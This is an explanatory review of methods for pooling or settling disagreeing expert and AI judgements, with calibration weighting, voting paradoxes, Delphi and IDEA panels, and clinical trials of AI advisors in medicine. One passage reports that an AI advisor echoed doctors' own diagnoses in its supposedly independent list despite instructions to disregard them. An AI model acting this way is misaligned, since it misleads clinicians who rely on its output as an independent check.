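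These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect counts of about 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst compares the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p*:

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

*N* is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose expert A's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Her intervals missed the truth eight times instead of the expected two, so *T* is about 12.4 and her calibration score is 0.006. Expert B's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, which gives a score of 0.83.

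An expert could score well on calibration by always giving very wide intervals, so the analyst also calculates an information score. It measures how concentrated an expert's intervals are compared with an even spread of probability over the whole plausible range. If that range runs from 0 to 100 for every question, A scores 1.15 by always answering 40, 50 and 60, while B scores 0.23 by always answering 20, 50 and 80.

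Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. A's product is about 0.007 and B's about 0.19, so A gets 3.5% of the weight and B 96.5%, even though A's answers are five times as informative. Calibration dominates because it can vary by factors of thousands, while information usually varies much less. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the best score on the seed questions, then combines the remaining experts' distributions in a linear pool.

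Poor calibration is common among experts. In 33 professional studies conducted after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. But 25 of the studies included at least one expert who scored above that level, and the organisers could not have identified these experts without a test.

### Do performance weights help on new questions?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which Cooke and Goossens examined 45 studies and found that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them. However, performance weights had a built-in advantage, because Cooke and Goossens scored the pools on the same seed questions, and by the same product of calibration and information, that had been used to choose the weights.

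Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst sets the weights using some of the seed questions and scores the pool on the others. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, an article in Resources that is sympathetic to the method, presents their results for 62 studies as clear evidence that performance weights are worth using.

Some of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges, however their answers are weighted. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts to compare ways of producing a single best estimate. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights and then taking the median was 46% better than combining their medians with equal weights. Pooling with performance weights was 65% better than the same baseline. Equal-weight pooling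 therefore achieved about seven tenths of the improvement without any seed questions.

Averaging experts' best guesses about quantities is also risky because some guesses may be very far off. Cooke (2026) reports in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so enormous errors are far more common than a normal distribution would predict. His simulations show that an average of such forecasts may never converge on a stable value, however many it includes.

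Critics of the classical model object that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst chooses, and that analysts use too few questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Studies typically use 10 to 30 seed questions. The objection about number is strongest when experts have similar skill, since a handful of questions can still identify an expert whose intervals nearly always miss the true value.

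Calleo identified another weakness in October 2026. The chi-square calculation assumes the seed questions are unrelated, but many studies ask about the same quantity in several places or years. One study of political violence had 21 seed questions, eight of which concerned the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. If 2016 was unexpectedly violent everywhere, that alone could make a well-calibrated expert miss all eight. Calleo estimated that the 21 questions held about as much information as 11 unrelated ones. In his simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

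Writing more questions of the same kind does not solve this. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them provides only about as much information as 15 unrelated questions. The political violence study gave 98% of the weight to one of its 15 experts. After Calleo's correction, that expert still had 85%, and the panel still looked poorly calibrated. The size of the correction also depends on assumptions about how the questions are related, which the data could not settle.

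Related questions also weaken the evidence from cross-validation. If an analyst randomly divides the questions about 2016 into two halves, an expert who happened to guess high will do well on both. She then gets credit for being right about one year, although the pool will have to answer questions about other years. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same half. He also found that the usual weights did no harm in his simulations, because most of the experts they penalised were poorly calibrated.

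The case for performance weights is good when the new questions closely resemble a varied set of seed questions, and weaker otherwise. Direct tests of the weights are rare because the outcomes of the real questions are seldom known during a study. If the seed questions are few or closely related, combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights is a reasonable default.

### Weighting a panel of AI systems

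Seed questions are much easier to use with AI systems, which can answer thousands of them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted Cooke's idea to language models answering multiple-choice exam questions. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. They replaced Cooke's two scores with the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. At their standard setting, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of those probabilities.

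They tested three leading models of similar ability, then added weaker ones to make a panel of seven. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the MMLU exam and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version.

| Panel | Exam | Best single model | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models | MMLU | 93.8 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Three similar models | MMLU-Pro | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
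| Seven mixed models | MMLU | 93.5 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Seven mixed models | MMLU-Pro | 88.0 | 83.8 | 87.8 |

Performance weights helped most in the mixed panel, where equal weights gave the weaker models too much influence. The weighted pools never beat the best single model by as much as one percentage point, and on the harder exam the seven-model pool fell slightly behind it. But the seven-model pool made fewer confident mistakes on MMLU-Pro, where it was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model. The seed questions came from the same exams and subjects as the test questions, so the results do not show that the weights would work on a different task.

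### The Dawid-Skene model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each judge's error rates and the probable right answers together when nobody has an answer key. Their example was anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients.

The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority's. Treating those answers as correct, it estimates how common the condition is and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each patient has the condition, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. If the condition has more than two grades, a table of how often each judge mistakes one grade for another replaces sensitivity and specificity.

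A judge's error rates determine how much her verdict changes the odds that a patient has the condition. A yes multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and a no multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Suppose half the patients have the condition. Judge A's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and those of judges B and C are both 70%. If A says yes and the others say no, the odds are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70)² ≈ 3.5, or a probability of 0.78. Under the model, A's answer is therefore more likely to be right, although a majority vote would reject it.

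This works only if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are copies of one AI system that is right 80% of the time. Half the cases are positive, and A's errors are unrelated to the copies' errors. B and C always agree with each other, and A agrees with them on 74% of cases. Under the independence assumption, this pattern is best explained by B and C being perfect and A being right 74% of the time. The procedure will therefore treat the copies' answers as certain and be wrong on 20% of cases, compared with 10% if it used A's answers alone.

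Real AI models are not identical copies, but their errors are correlated (0.56 among three leading models, as mentioned earlier), which pushes the estimates in the same direction. Adding cases would only increase the statistical model's confidence in the wrong explanation. An analyst can protect against this by obtaining independent reference answers for a sample of cases, or by counting closely related systems as one judge. Similarly, if human experts all learned the same mistaken rule, the estimated "true" answer will follow that rule, and the expert who has noticed the mistake will appear the least reliable.

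### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority can be wrong because most people know one fact and only a few know another that corrects it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the better-informed minority without knowing anyone's track record. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

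For example, suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so it is surprisingly popular. It is also correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect many others to get it wrong, while people who don't know it expect most others to agree with them.

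The argument compares two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital, and 80% of people say it is. In the other, it is not the capital, and 65% say it is, because some people have learned about Harrisburg. Respondents know these percentages but are unsure which world they live in, so their average prediction of the vote falls between 65% and 80%. The actual vote is 65%, and a vote below the prediction occurs only in the world where Philadelphia is not the capital.

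Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. At that rate, if a majority vote got 30 of 100 questions wrong, the rule would get about 24 wrong.

The rule depends on the minority being better informed, not just aware that it is a minority. If 10% of respondents believe a conspiracy theory and respondents predict, on average, that 6% will, the rule selects the theory. The rule also requires a fairly large group. With 100 respondents, the margin of error on a 65% vote is about 9 percentage points, almost as large as the gap in the Philadelphia example. In a panel of three doctors, a single changed vote moves the result by 33 points. Ranking several options is harder still because the original version requires votes on every possible order,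 and five options have 120 possible orders. Hosseini and colleagues (2021) developed versions that require less input.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Combining yes-or-no judgements is harder when one answer depends logically on others. Suppose three doctors agree that a patient should get a blood thinner if and only if she has a blood clot and the drug is safe for her.

| | Has a clot? | Is the drug safe? | Treat? |
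|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Doctor 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three doctors can each make consistent judgements and still reach contradictory conclusions by majority vote. A majority may say that a patient has a clot, and a majority that the drug is safe, yet a majority may refuse the treatment that follows from those two answers. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It can equally arise if one of the three judges is an AI system.

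List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments: An Impossibility Result* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of judgements from each person, give everyone equal influence, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only people's judgements on that proposition. When the propositions are connected as they are here, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

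Any solution must give something up. In a premise-based procedure, the doctors vote on the clot and the safety of the drug, and the decision to treat follows. In a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on treatment, and the group withholds the drug without a shared reason. Both procedures give up treating all propositions the same way. The hospital can instead let one doctor decide, which gives up equal influence. It can also require a majority of more than two thirds, but in this example no proposition would pass, so the group would avoid contradiction without reaching a decision. Discussion may prevent the conflict by bringing the doctors' views close enough together, but no procedure can guarantee that it will.

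Whether doctors vote on premises or on conclusions affects which errors occur. Suppose each doctor is right about each premise 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Among patients who need the drug, premise-based voting treats 80% and conclusion-based voting treats 70%. Among patients for whom only one of the two premises is true, premise-based voting wrongly treats 9% and conclusion-based voting wrongly treats 7%. A hospital that fears missed treatment more than unnecessary treatment has a reason to vote on premises, but it should choose the method before it knows how the doctors will vote.

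Using probabilities does not fully remove the problem. Suppose one doctor puts the probability of a clot at 0.9 and the probability that the drug is safe at 0.1, while another puts them at 0.1 and 0.9. Both consider the two questions unrelated, so each puts the probability that treatment is right at 0.09, and the average is also 0.09. If the group averages the doctors' probabilities for each question first, it gets 0.5 for each and 0.25 for both together. If treatment is worthwhile when the probability that it is right exceeds 0.2, the patient gets the drug under the second method but not the first.

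### What the methods need and what a pooled number hides

A clinic can use only the methods for which it has the data:

| Method | What it needs | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | A probability or distribution from each expert | The experts have separate evidence, so the average is too cautious |
| Logarithmic pool, with or without extremizing | Probabilities, and an idea of how much evidence the experts share | An expert gives an extreme estimate without good grounds, or the pool counts shared evidence twice |
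| Cooke's model | Ranges from each expert, and seed questions from the same field | The seed questions are few, closely related or unlike the real ones |
| Dawid-Skene | Many cases, each judged by several people or systems whose judgements recur | The judges make the same errors |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Answers and predictions from a large group | The minority is misinformed |
| Voting on premises or conclusions | Yes-or-no judgements, and agreement on how the premises lead to the decision | The organisers choose the procedure after seeing the votes |

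A radiologist who reports only "recall" or "normal" does not give a probability, although a formula could use her known error rates to update the AI system's estimate. A majority vote between one radiologist and one AI system also requires a third judge when they disagree.

A pooled estimate of 0.70 can come from two experts who both said 0.70, or from one who said 0.99 and another who said 0.41. In the second case, one of them may have seen something the other missed, and a conversation between them could help more than any formula. Publishing the individual estimates alongside the pooled one lets readers see when this may have happened. The experts may also have understood the question differently. If the doctor's 0.9 is the chance that the patient will ever develop the disease and the AI system's 0.5 is the chance that she has it now, their average of 0.70 is not an estimate of either.

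## Settling differences between experts through discussion

Discussion lets a doctor point out a faint shadow on a scan to a colleague who missed it, which averaging their answers cannot do. In an open meeting, however, one confident person's mistake can spread to everyone else. Researchers have therefore designed procedures in which experts share their reasons but keep their answers private.

### The Delphi method

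The Delphi method originated at RAND, an American research organisation, around 1950. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical version, in which a facilitator questions a panel in writing and the members never learn who gave which answer.

In the first round, panellists list the issues they think matter, and the facilitator turns the lists into a questionnaire. In the second, each panellist privately answers it with numerical estimates. The facilitator then sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. From the third round on, panellists may change their estimates, and the facilitator may ask anyone outside the middle half to explain their estimate, again anonymously. The rounds end when the answers stop changing much. The panel's answer is the mean or median of the final estimates, weighted equally.

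Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with a simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted. Delphi was more accurate in 12 and less accurate in two, and two found no substantial difference. This tally overstates the evidence for Delphi, because only five of the 12 reported a significant improvement, and two of those may have used the same data. In the other seven, the advantage was not significant, appeared on most questions but not all, or held only under certain conditions. In one of these seven, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five comparisons and worse in one, with two ties and one mixed result.

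Many studies compared a panel's last round with its own first round, so some of the improvement may come from thinking twice. Two experiments checked this with control groups who revised their estimates without feedback, and found that feedback either didn't help or made the results worse. But experimenters usually gave panels little more than the average. In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared people who saw others' reasons, people who saw only averages, and people who saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their estimates least, but their accuracy improved most. Their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth, while the other groups' changes did not. The benefit of Delphi therefore seems to depend on exchanging reasons, although few experiments have tested this directly.

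### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss the question directly but still answer in private. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends the protocol for planning trials in rare diseases, where data are scarce. One such trial would have needed 513 children by the conventional calculation, but the researchers expected to recruit 40.

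Each expert investigates the question alone, then gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and her confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value is in that range. An analyst rescales the ranges to a common level of confidence. For example, if an expert's best estimate is 10 and she is 50% confident in a range of 6 to 20, the analyst multiplies the distance from 10 to each end of the range by 80/50 to get an 80% range of 3.6 to 26.

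The experts then see everyone's estimates, without names, and discuss them. A facilitator asks the experts with the highest and lowest estimates for their reasons and clears up any differences in how people read the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first. The analyst averages these final estimates, and nobody has to agree with the result.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested this by email with questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers became known months later. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and 58 of them, in eight groups, stayed for the second. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish observers would count, on average, in two minutes at a particular reef. A participant who had answered 60 looked at the data again during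 the discussion and changed his answer to 0.6, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

On the study's error scale, where 0 is perfect, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group average scored about 0.032. After discussion, the group figure fell to 0.027. Simple averaging therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement and the second round for about one third. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after it, a difference of one question out of the 13 that the researchers could score.

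When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time, so the gain probably came from large corrections like the one about starfish. Hemming and colleagues did not include a control group that revised its answers without discussion, so they could not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reconsidering.

### Structured adjudication of sleep stages

Delphi and IDEA produce numbers that an analyst can average. Experts who must choose between named categories need another way to reach a single answer. Sleep technologists, for example, divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone into 30-second windows. They label each window as wakefulness, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep or one of three other sleep stages.

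For *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues randomly divided 36 technologists into 12 panels of three. Each panel scored one patient's recording. The panel members first worked alone, and they disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%).

The three then took turns reviewing the disputed windows online. Each reviewer saw the current labels and any reasons that earlier reviewers, identified by pseudonyms, had given. She then chose a label again, cited at least one rule from the scoring guidelines, and marked how far the evidence met that rule. For example, one rule assigns a window to REM sleep if it shows rapid eye movements, low muscle tone in the chin, and weak brain waves of mixed frequency. A dispute counted as resolved when all three labels matched.

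Each technologist had one turn. Afterwards, 1,667 disputes, or 37%, remained unresolved. Full agreement had risen from 56% of all windows to 84%.

Schaekermann and colleagues examined which factors predicted an initial dispute and which predicted that it would last. The table shows their main results converted to odds ratios, which compare the odds with a factor present to the odds without it. A dash means the association was not statistically significant.

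| Factor | Initial dispute | Dispute remains |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members differ in experience | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Panel members work in different places | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Panel members differ in credentials | – | 0.4 |
| Only some use a frequency filter | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Only some adjust the height of the signal | 1.2 | – |
| Patient has Parkinson's disease | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Patient has Alzheimer's disease | 1.3 | – |
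| Brain signal is more complex than usual | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Display settings are the easiest of these to change. In an earlier session, experts sometimes agreed as soon as they adjusted the display. Letting a reviewer see the recording with a colleague's settings could therefore resolve some disputes with little effort.

The figures for panel members' backgrounds and patients' diseases are less reliable than the number of windows suggests, because each panel scored a different patient and only three patients had each disease. A panel whose members were unusually prone to disagree could make its patient's disease look like a source of disagreement.

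The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was that only some reviewers cited slow-wave activity (the large, slow brain waves of deep sleep), which multiplied the odds by more than 160. Much of this association comes from the procedure, which requires reviewers who choose different sleep stages to cite different rules. The association helps locate the point of disagreement, but it does not explain why reviewers failed to resolve it. If a panel keeps splitting over slow waves, a clearer rule about them may help more than another round of discussion.

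Adjudication also significantly reduced the overall share of sleep labelled as REM, with changes in individual recordings ranging from −7.5% to +1.4%. Doctors use this share to judge whether treatment for sleep apnoea is working, and older people with little REM sleep are more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. The technologists trusted the adjudicated labels more than their own first ones, but the study had no independent reference answer, so it cannot show whether discussion made the measure more accurate.

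### How discussion goes wrong

People may defer to rank instead of evidence. Before the main study, Schaekermann and colleagues recorded three technologists settling disputes, first in one room and later by video. The discussions sometimes favoured the most dominant person or the one who seemed most expert. The researchers therefore hid names and backgrounds in the online version. In a pilot, most comments were about the scoring rules and few were about people. No comparison panel worked with names visible, so it is unknown whether hiding them improved the decisions.

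There is better evidence that rank is a poor guide to accuracy. Hemming and colleagues found no important correlation between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the ranges men gave with 80% confidence contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women's somewhat wider ranges.

The first person to speak can also influence everyone who follows. Delphi and IDEA guard against this by collecting all the first estimates before showing any of them. This seems to make people hold on to their own views. In the reef study, those who stayed for the second round changed their best estimates on a median of only three of the 13 questions. Holding on to their views protects the panel from an early speaker's error, but it can also lead experts to keep their own errors after a colleague has explained them.

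Members of the sleep panels were less protected from each other's influence because they reviewed the disputes in turn. The first reviewer saw no reasons from colleagues, while the third saw reasons from two. If the first two agreed, the third reviewer's choice determined whether the dispute was resolved. Schaekermann and colleagues set the order by availability, not at random, so we cannot tell from their results how much the order mattered.

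Pressure to conform is harder to detect, since a group that gives in looks the same as a group that has been persuaded. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three technologists discuss 30 disputed windows face to face. They had no time limit and could declare any window irresolvable, but they reached unanimity on all 30. One technologist's original labels matched the final ones about as often as expected by chance (a kappa of 0.02, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the other two). Yet across all 1,920 windows in the study, this technologist had agreed with the majority about as often as the other two had. He or she may have been wrong about the hard windows and accepted good arguments, or may have given in.

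Anonymous panels left 37% of their disputes open, but each member had only one turn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of social pressure. The usual safeguard against that pressure is to have panellists give their final answers privately, with no requirement to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds for this purpose. Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment supports also giving panellists reasons as well as the average, so that they can respond to something other than the majority's position.

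Discussion can also make experts' errors less independent, even when nobody feels pressure. By the earlier formula for the effective number of judges, five experts with independent errors count as five judges. If discussion raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, they count as only 1.7 independent judges. Their average would then be less accurate than before unless discussion also reduced each expert's typical squared error by at least two thirds.

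Recruiting people who know different things gives a panel more to gain from discussion. Rowe and Wright mention a study in which all panellists had the same information, and Delphi did no better than averaging. Another safeguard is to have several small groups reach consensus independently, then average their answers. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which averaging groups' consensus answers to general-knowledge questions worked better than averaging individual answers.

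### Keeping disputed labels uncertain

Some procedures aim for agreement. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods* describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts discuss their individual judgements until they reach a consensus. The philosopher Miriam Solomon objects to aiming for consensus, because dissenters often rely on particular data or insights that the group loses when they give in. Her objection is weaker when the group agrees on a range of values wide enough to reflect its doubt than when it agrees on a single label such as "REM".

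Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, describe how three retina specialists produced labels for testing AI systems. The specialists disagreed on 170 of 499 images and reviewed each disputed image until they were unanimous or had completed 15 rounds. Like majority labels, the final labels do not show which images the specialists had disputed. Among ten less specialised eye-care professionals, those who read the discussions understood the correct diagnoses better than those who learned only which of their answers were wrong. The first group also became significantly more accurate on one of four diseases.

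In *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency*, Harrell (2024) recommends that each expert record a probability and that the analyst use the average in later calculations. Suppose three doctors put the probability that a patient has a certain syndrome at 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. The average is 0.6, but if the doctors had to answer yes or no, they would vote two to one for "no". Harrell ranks a majority vote as preserving the least information and the share of yes votes as preserving somewhat more.

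A researcher who wants to study only patients with the syndrome can still use the 0.6, through a technique called multiple imputation. She makes, for example, ten copies of the dataset and includes this patient in each with a probability of 0.6, so he appears in about six. She then runs the analysis on every copy and averages the results. If the results barely differ between copies, the dispute doesn't matter for her question.

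The same approach works for a sleep recording. Suppose it has 800 windows of sleep, of which 150 are clearly REM and 50 are disputed, and each disputed window has a 0.6 probability of being REM. Labelling all the disputed windows as REM gives a REM share of 25%, and labelling none of them as REM gives 18.8%. Using the probabilities gives (150 + 50 × 0.6) / 800, or 22.5%.

The certainty of the 22.5% figure depends on whether the disputes are connected. If they are independent, about 95% of the copies will give a share between 21.6% and 23.4%. But if all 50 depend on one unclear rule, they are either all REM or all something else, so each copy should settle them with a single draw. About six in ten copies will then give 25%, and the rest 18.8%. For a doctor who would act on a share below 20%, the chance that the patient is below that limit is negligible in the first case and 40% in the second.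 Connected disputes occurred in the face-to-face study, where three of the 30 disagreements disappeared once the technologists had settled a nearby window. Experts should therefore record what each dispute depends on as well as its probability.

A recorded probability is only as reliable as the experts' calibration, which is difficult to check without a reference answer. It can also be ambiguous. During a change from one sleep stage to another, 0.6 might mean a 60% chance that the whole window is REM or a belief that REM fills 60% of it. If experts apply different legitimate standards, as the psychiatrists rating replies about mental health did, reporting a result under each standard is better than reporting an average.

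A clinic still has to decide whether to treat the patient whose probability is 0.6. He should get treatment if it is worthwhile above 0.5, but not if it is risky enough to require 0.7. A consensus label of "yes" would have led to treatment in both cases.

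## Showing people an AI's contrary judgement, and how they respond

Many clinics have no panel or tiebreaker to consult when an AI advisor contradicts the clinician who examined the patient. She has to settle the disagreement herself, and her decision may depend on how and when she learns of it.

Software can record an expert's answer before it shows her the AI's. It can interrupt her only when the two answers conflict, or list where they agree and differ. It can also show her two AI systems that contradict each other.

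### Who answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested the order in which doctor and AI give their judgements. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4, now an old model, with custom instructions. Physicians scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing how each had been produced.

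In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary reference sources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised what they had written. The system could also produce a table that listed each diagnosis, whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and a short critique of it.

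| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone (first answers of the second group) | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This AI outscored the unaided doctors, so being drawn towards its answers would usually help them. With a weaker system, seeing its analysis first could lower their scores.

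The doctors answered before seeing the AI's analysis and again afterwards. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. However, no doctors reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone, as in the Delphi studies.

The order of answering also affected the AI. When the doctor answered first, all three of her diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though its instructions were to disregard her answers. A doctor who takes such a match as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. A safer design would send the AI only the case, store both answers, and then compare them.

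The trial can't show how much the comparison table helped, because neither group worked without it. Everett and colleagues point to an earlier trial with the same cases, in which ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. But 32% of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience may explain part of the difference.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

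Comparing every answer with an AI's takes a busy clinician time, so Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that interrupts clinicians only over serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how the tool uses GPT-4o to check the notes whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means GPT-4o found no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red warning blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, after which she can change her decision or keep it.

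One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The threshold for a red warning also mattered, because early versions issued so many about gaps in the patient's history that clinicians might have begun to ignore all red warnings.

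From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The software also checked the other half's notes but hid the results, so researchers could count the warnings those clinicians would have seen. Outside physicians rated a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped write it.

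Installing the alerts alone had achieved much less. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. Penda then made the software faster, had colleagues coach clinicians, and told each clinician how her rate of unresolved warnings compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

That rate is a risky target, because a clinician who rightly rejects a bad warning also leaves it unresolved. Ranking clinicians by it rewards those who rely too much on the AI as well as those who are attentive. A fairer measure would have reviewers check a sample of overrides and count only the mistaken ones against the clinician. A green tick also did not always mean that the treatment was correct. The raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the final check of treatment was green, compared with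 68% where it was red.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. The analysis covered 9,347 patients at 16 Penda clinics, and this time clinicians had no extra incentives to follow the alerts. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, although a modest benefit remains possible. Reviewers did, however, rate the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool.

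An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial:

| What the panel assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| What the clinician did | 195 followed it fully, 573 partly, 232 not at all |
| Whether the response was clinically justified | 284 yes, 716 no |

Underreliance was therefore much more common than the opposite error, but it was often only partial. Clinicians completely ignored only 232 warnings, so they followed at least some of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses. However, the panel worked from records, and clinicians who had seen the patients may have had reasons they didn't write down.

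### The arithmetic of overrides

A person with the power to override an AI system can correct its errors, but she can also overrule correct answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the effect on accuracy is:

gain over the AI alone = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrules. Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who corrects half of its 100 errors gains 50 correct answers, but she loses that gain if she also overrules 50 of the 900 correct answers, or about 5.6%.

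The limit gets stricter as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Share of correct answers she can overrule before the gain disappears, if she corrects half its errors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

Overriding yes-or-no answers raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. When there are more than two possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another.

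Showing experts an AI's contrary judgement is useful only if they can tell when to override it, and being good at the job doesn't guarantee that they can. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they will disagree on about 26, with the AI right in 18 and the doctor in 8. If she always insists on her own answer, accuracy falls from the AI's 90% to 80%. If she overrides the AI only in six cases where she has strong evidence, and is right in five, accuracy rises to 94%.

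Some errors are also worse than others. If missing a cancer is as bad as ten unnecessary recalls, changing an AI's "normal" to "recall" is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above one in eleven. Such overrides could do more good than harm overall even if most of them were wrong. A clinic should therefore count them separately from overrides that change "recall" to "normal".

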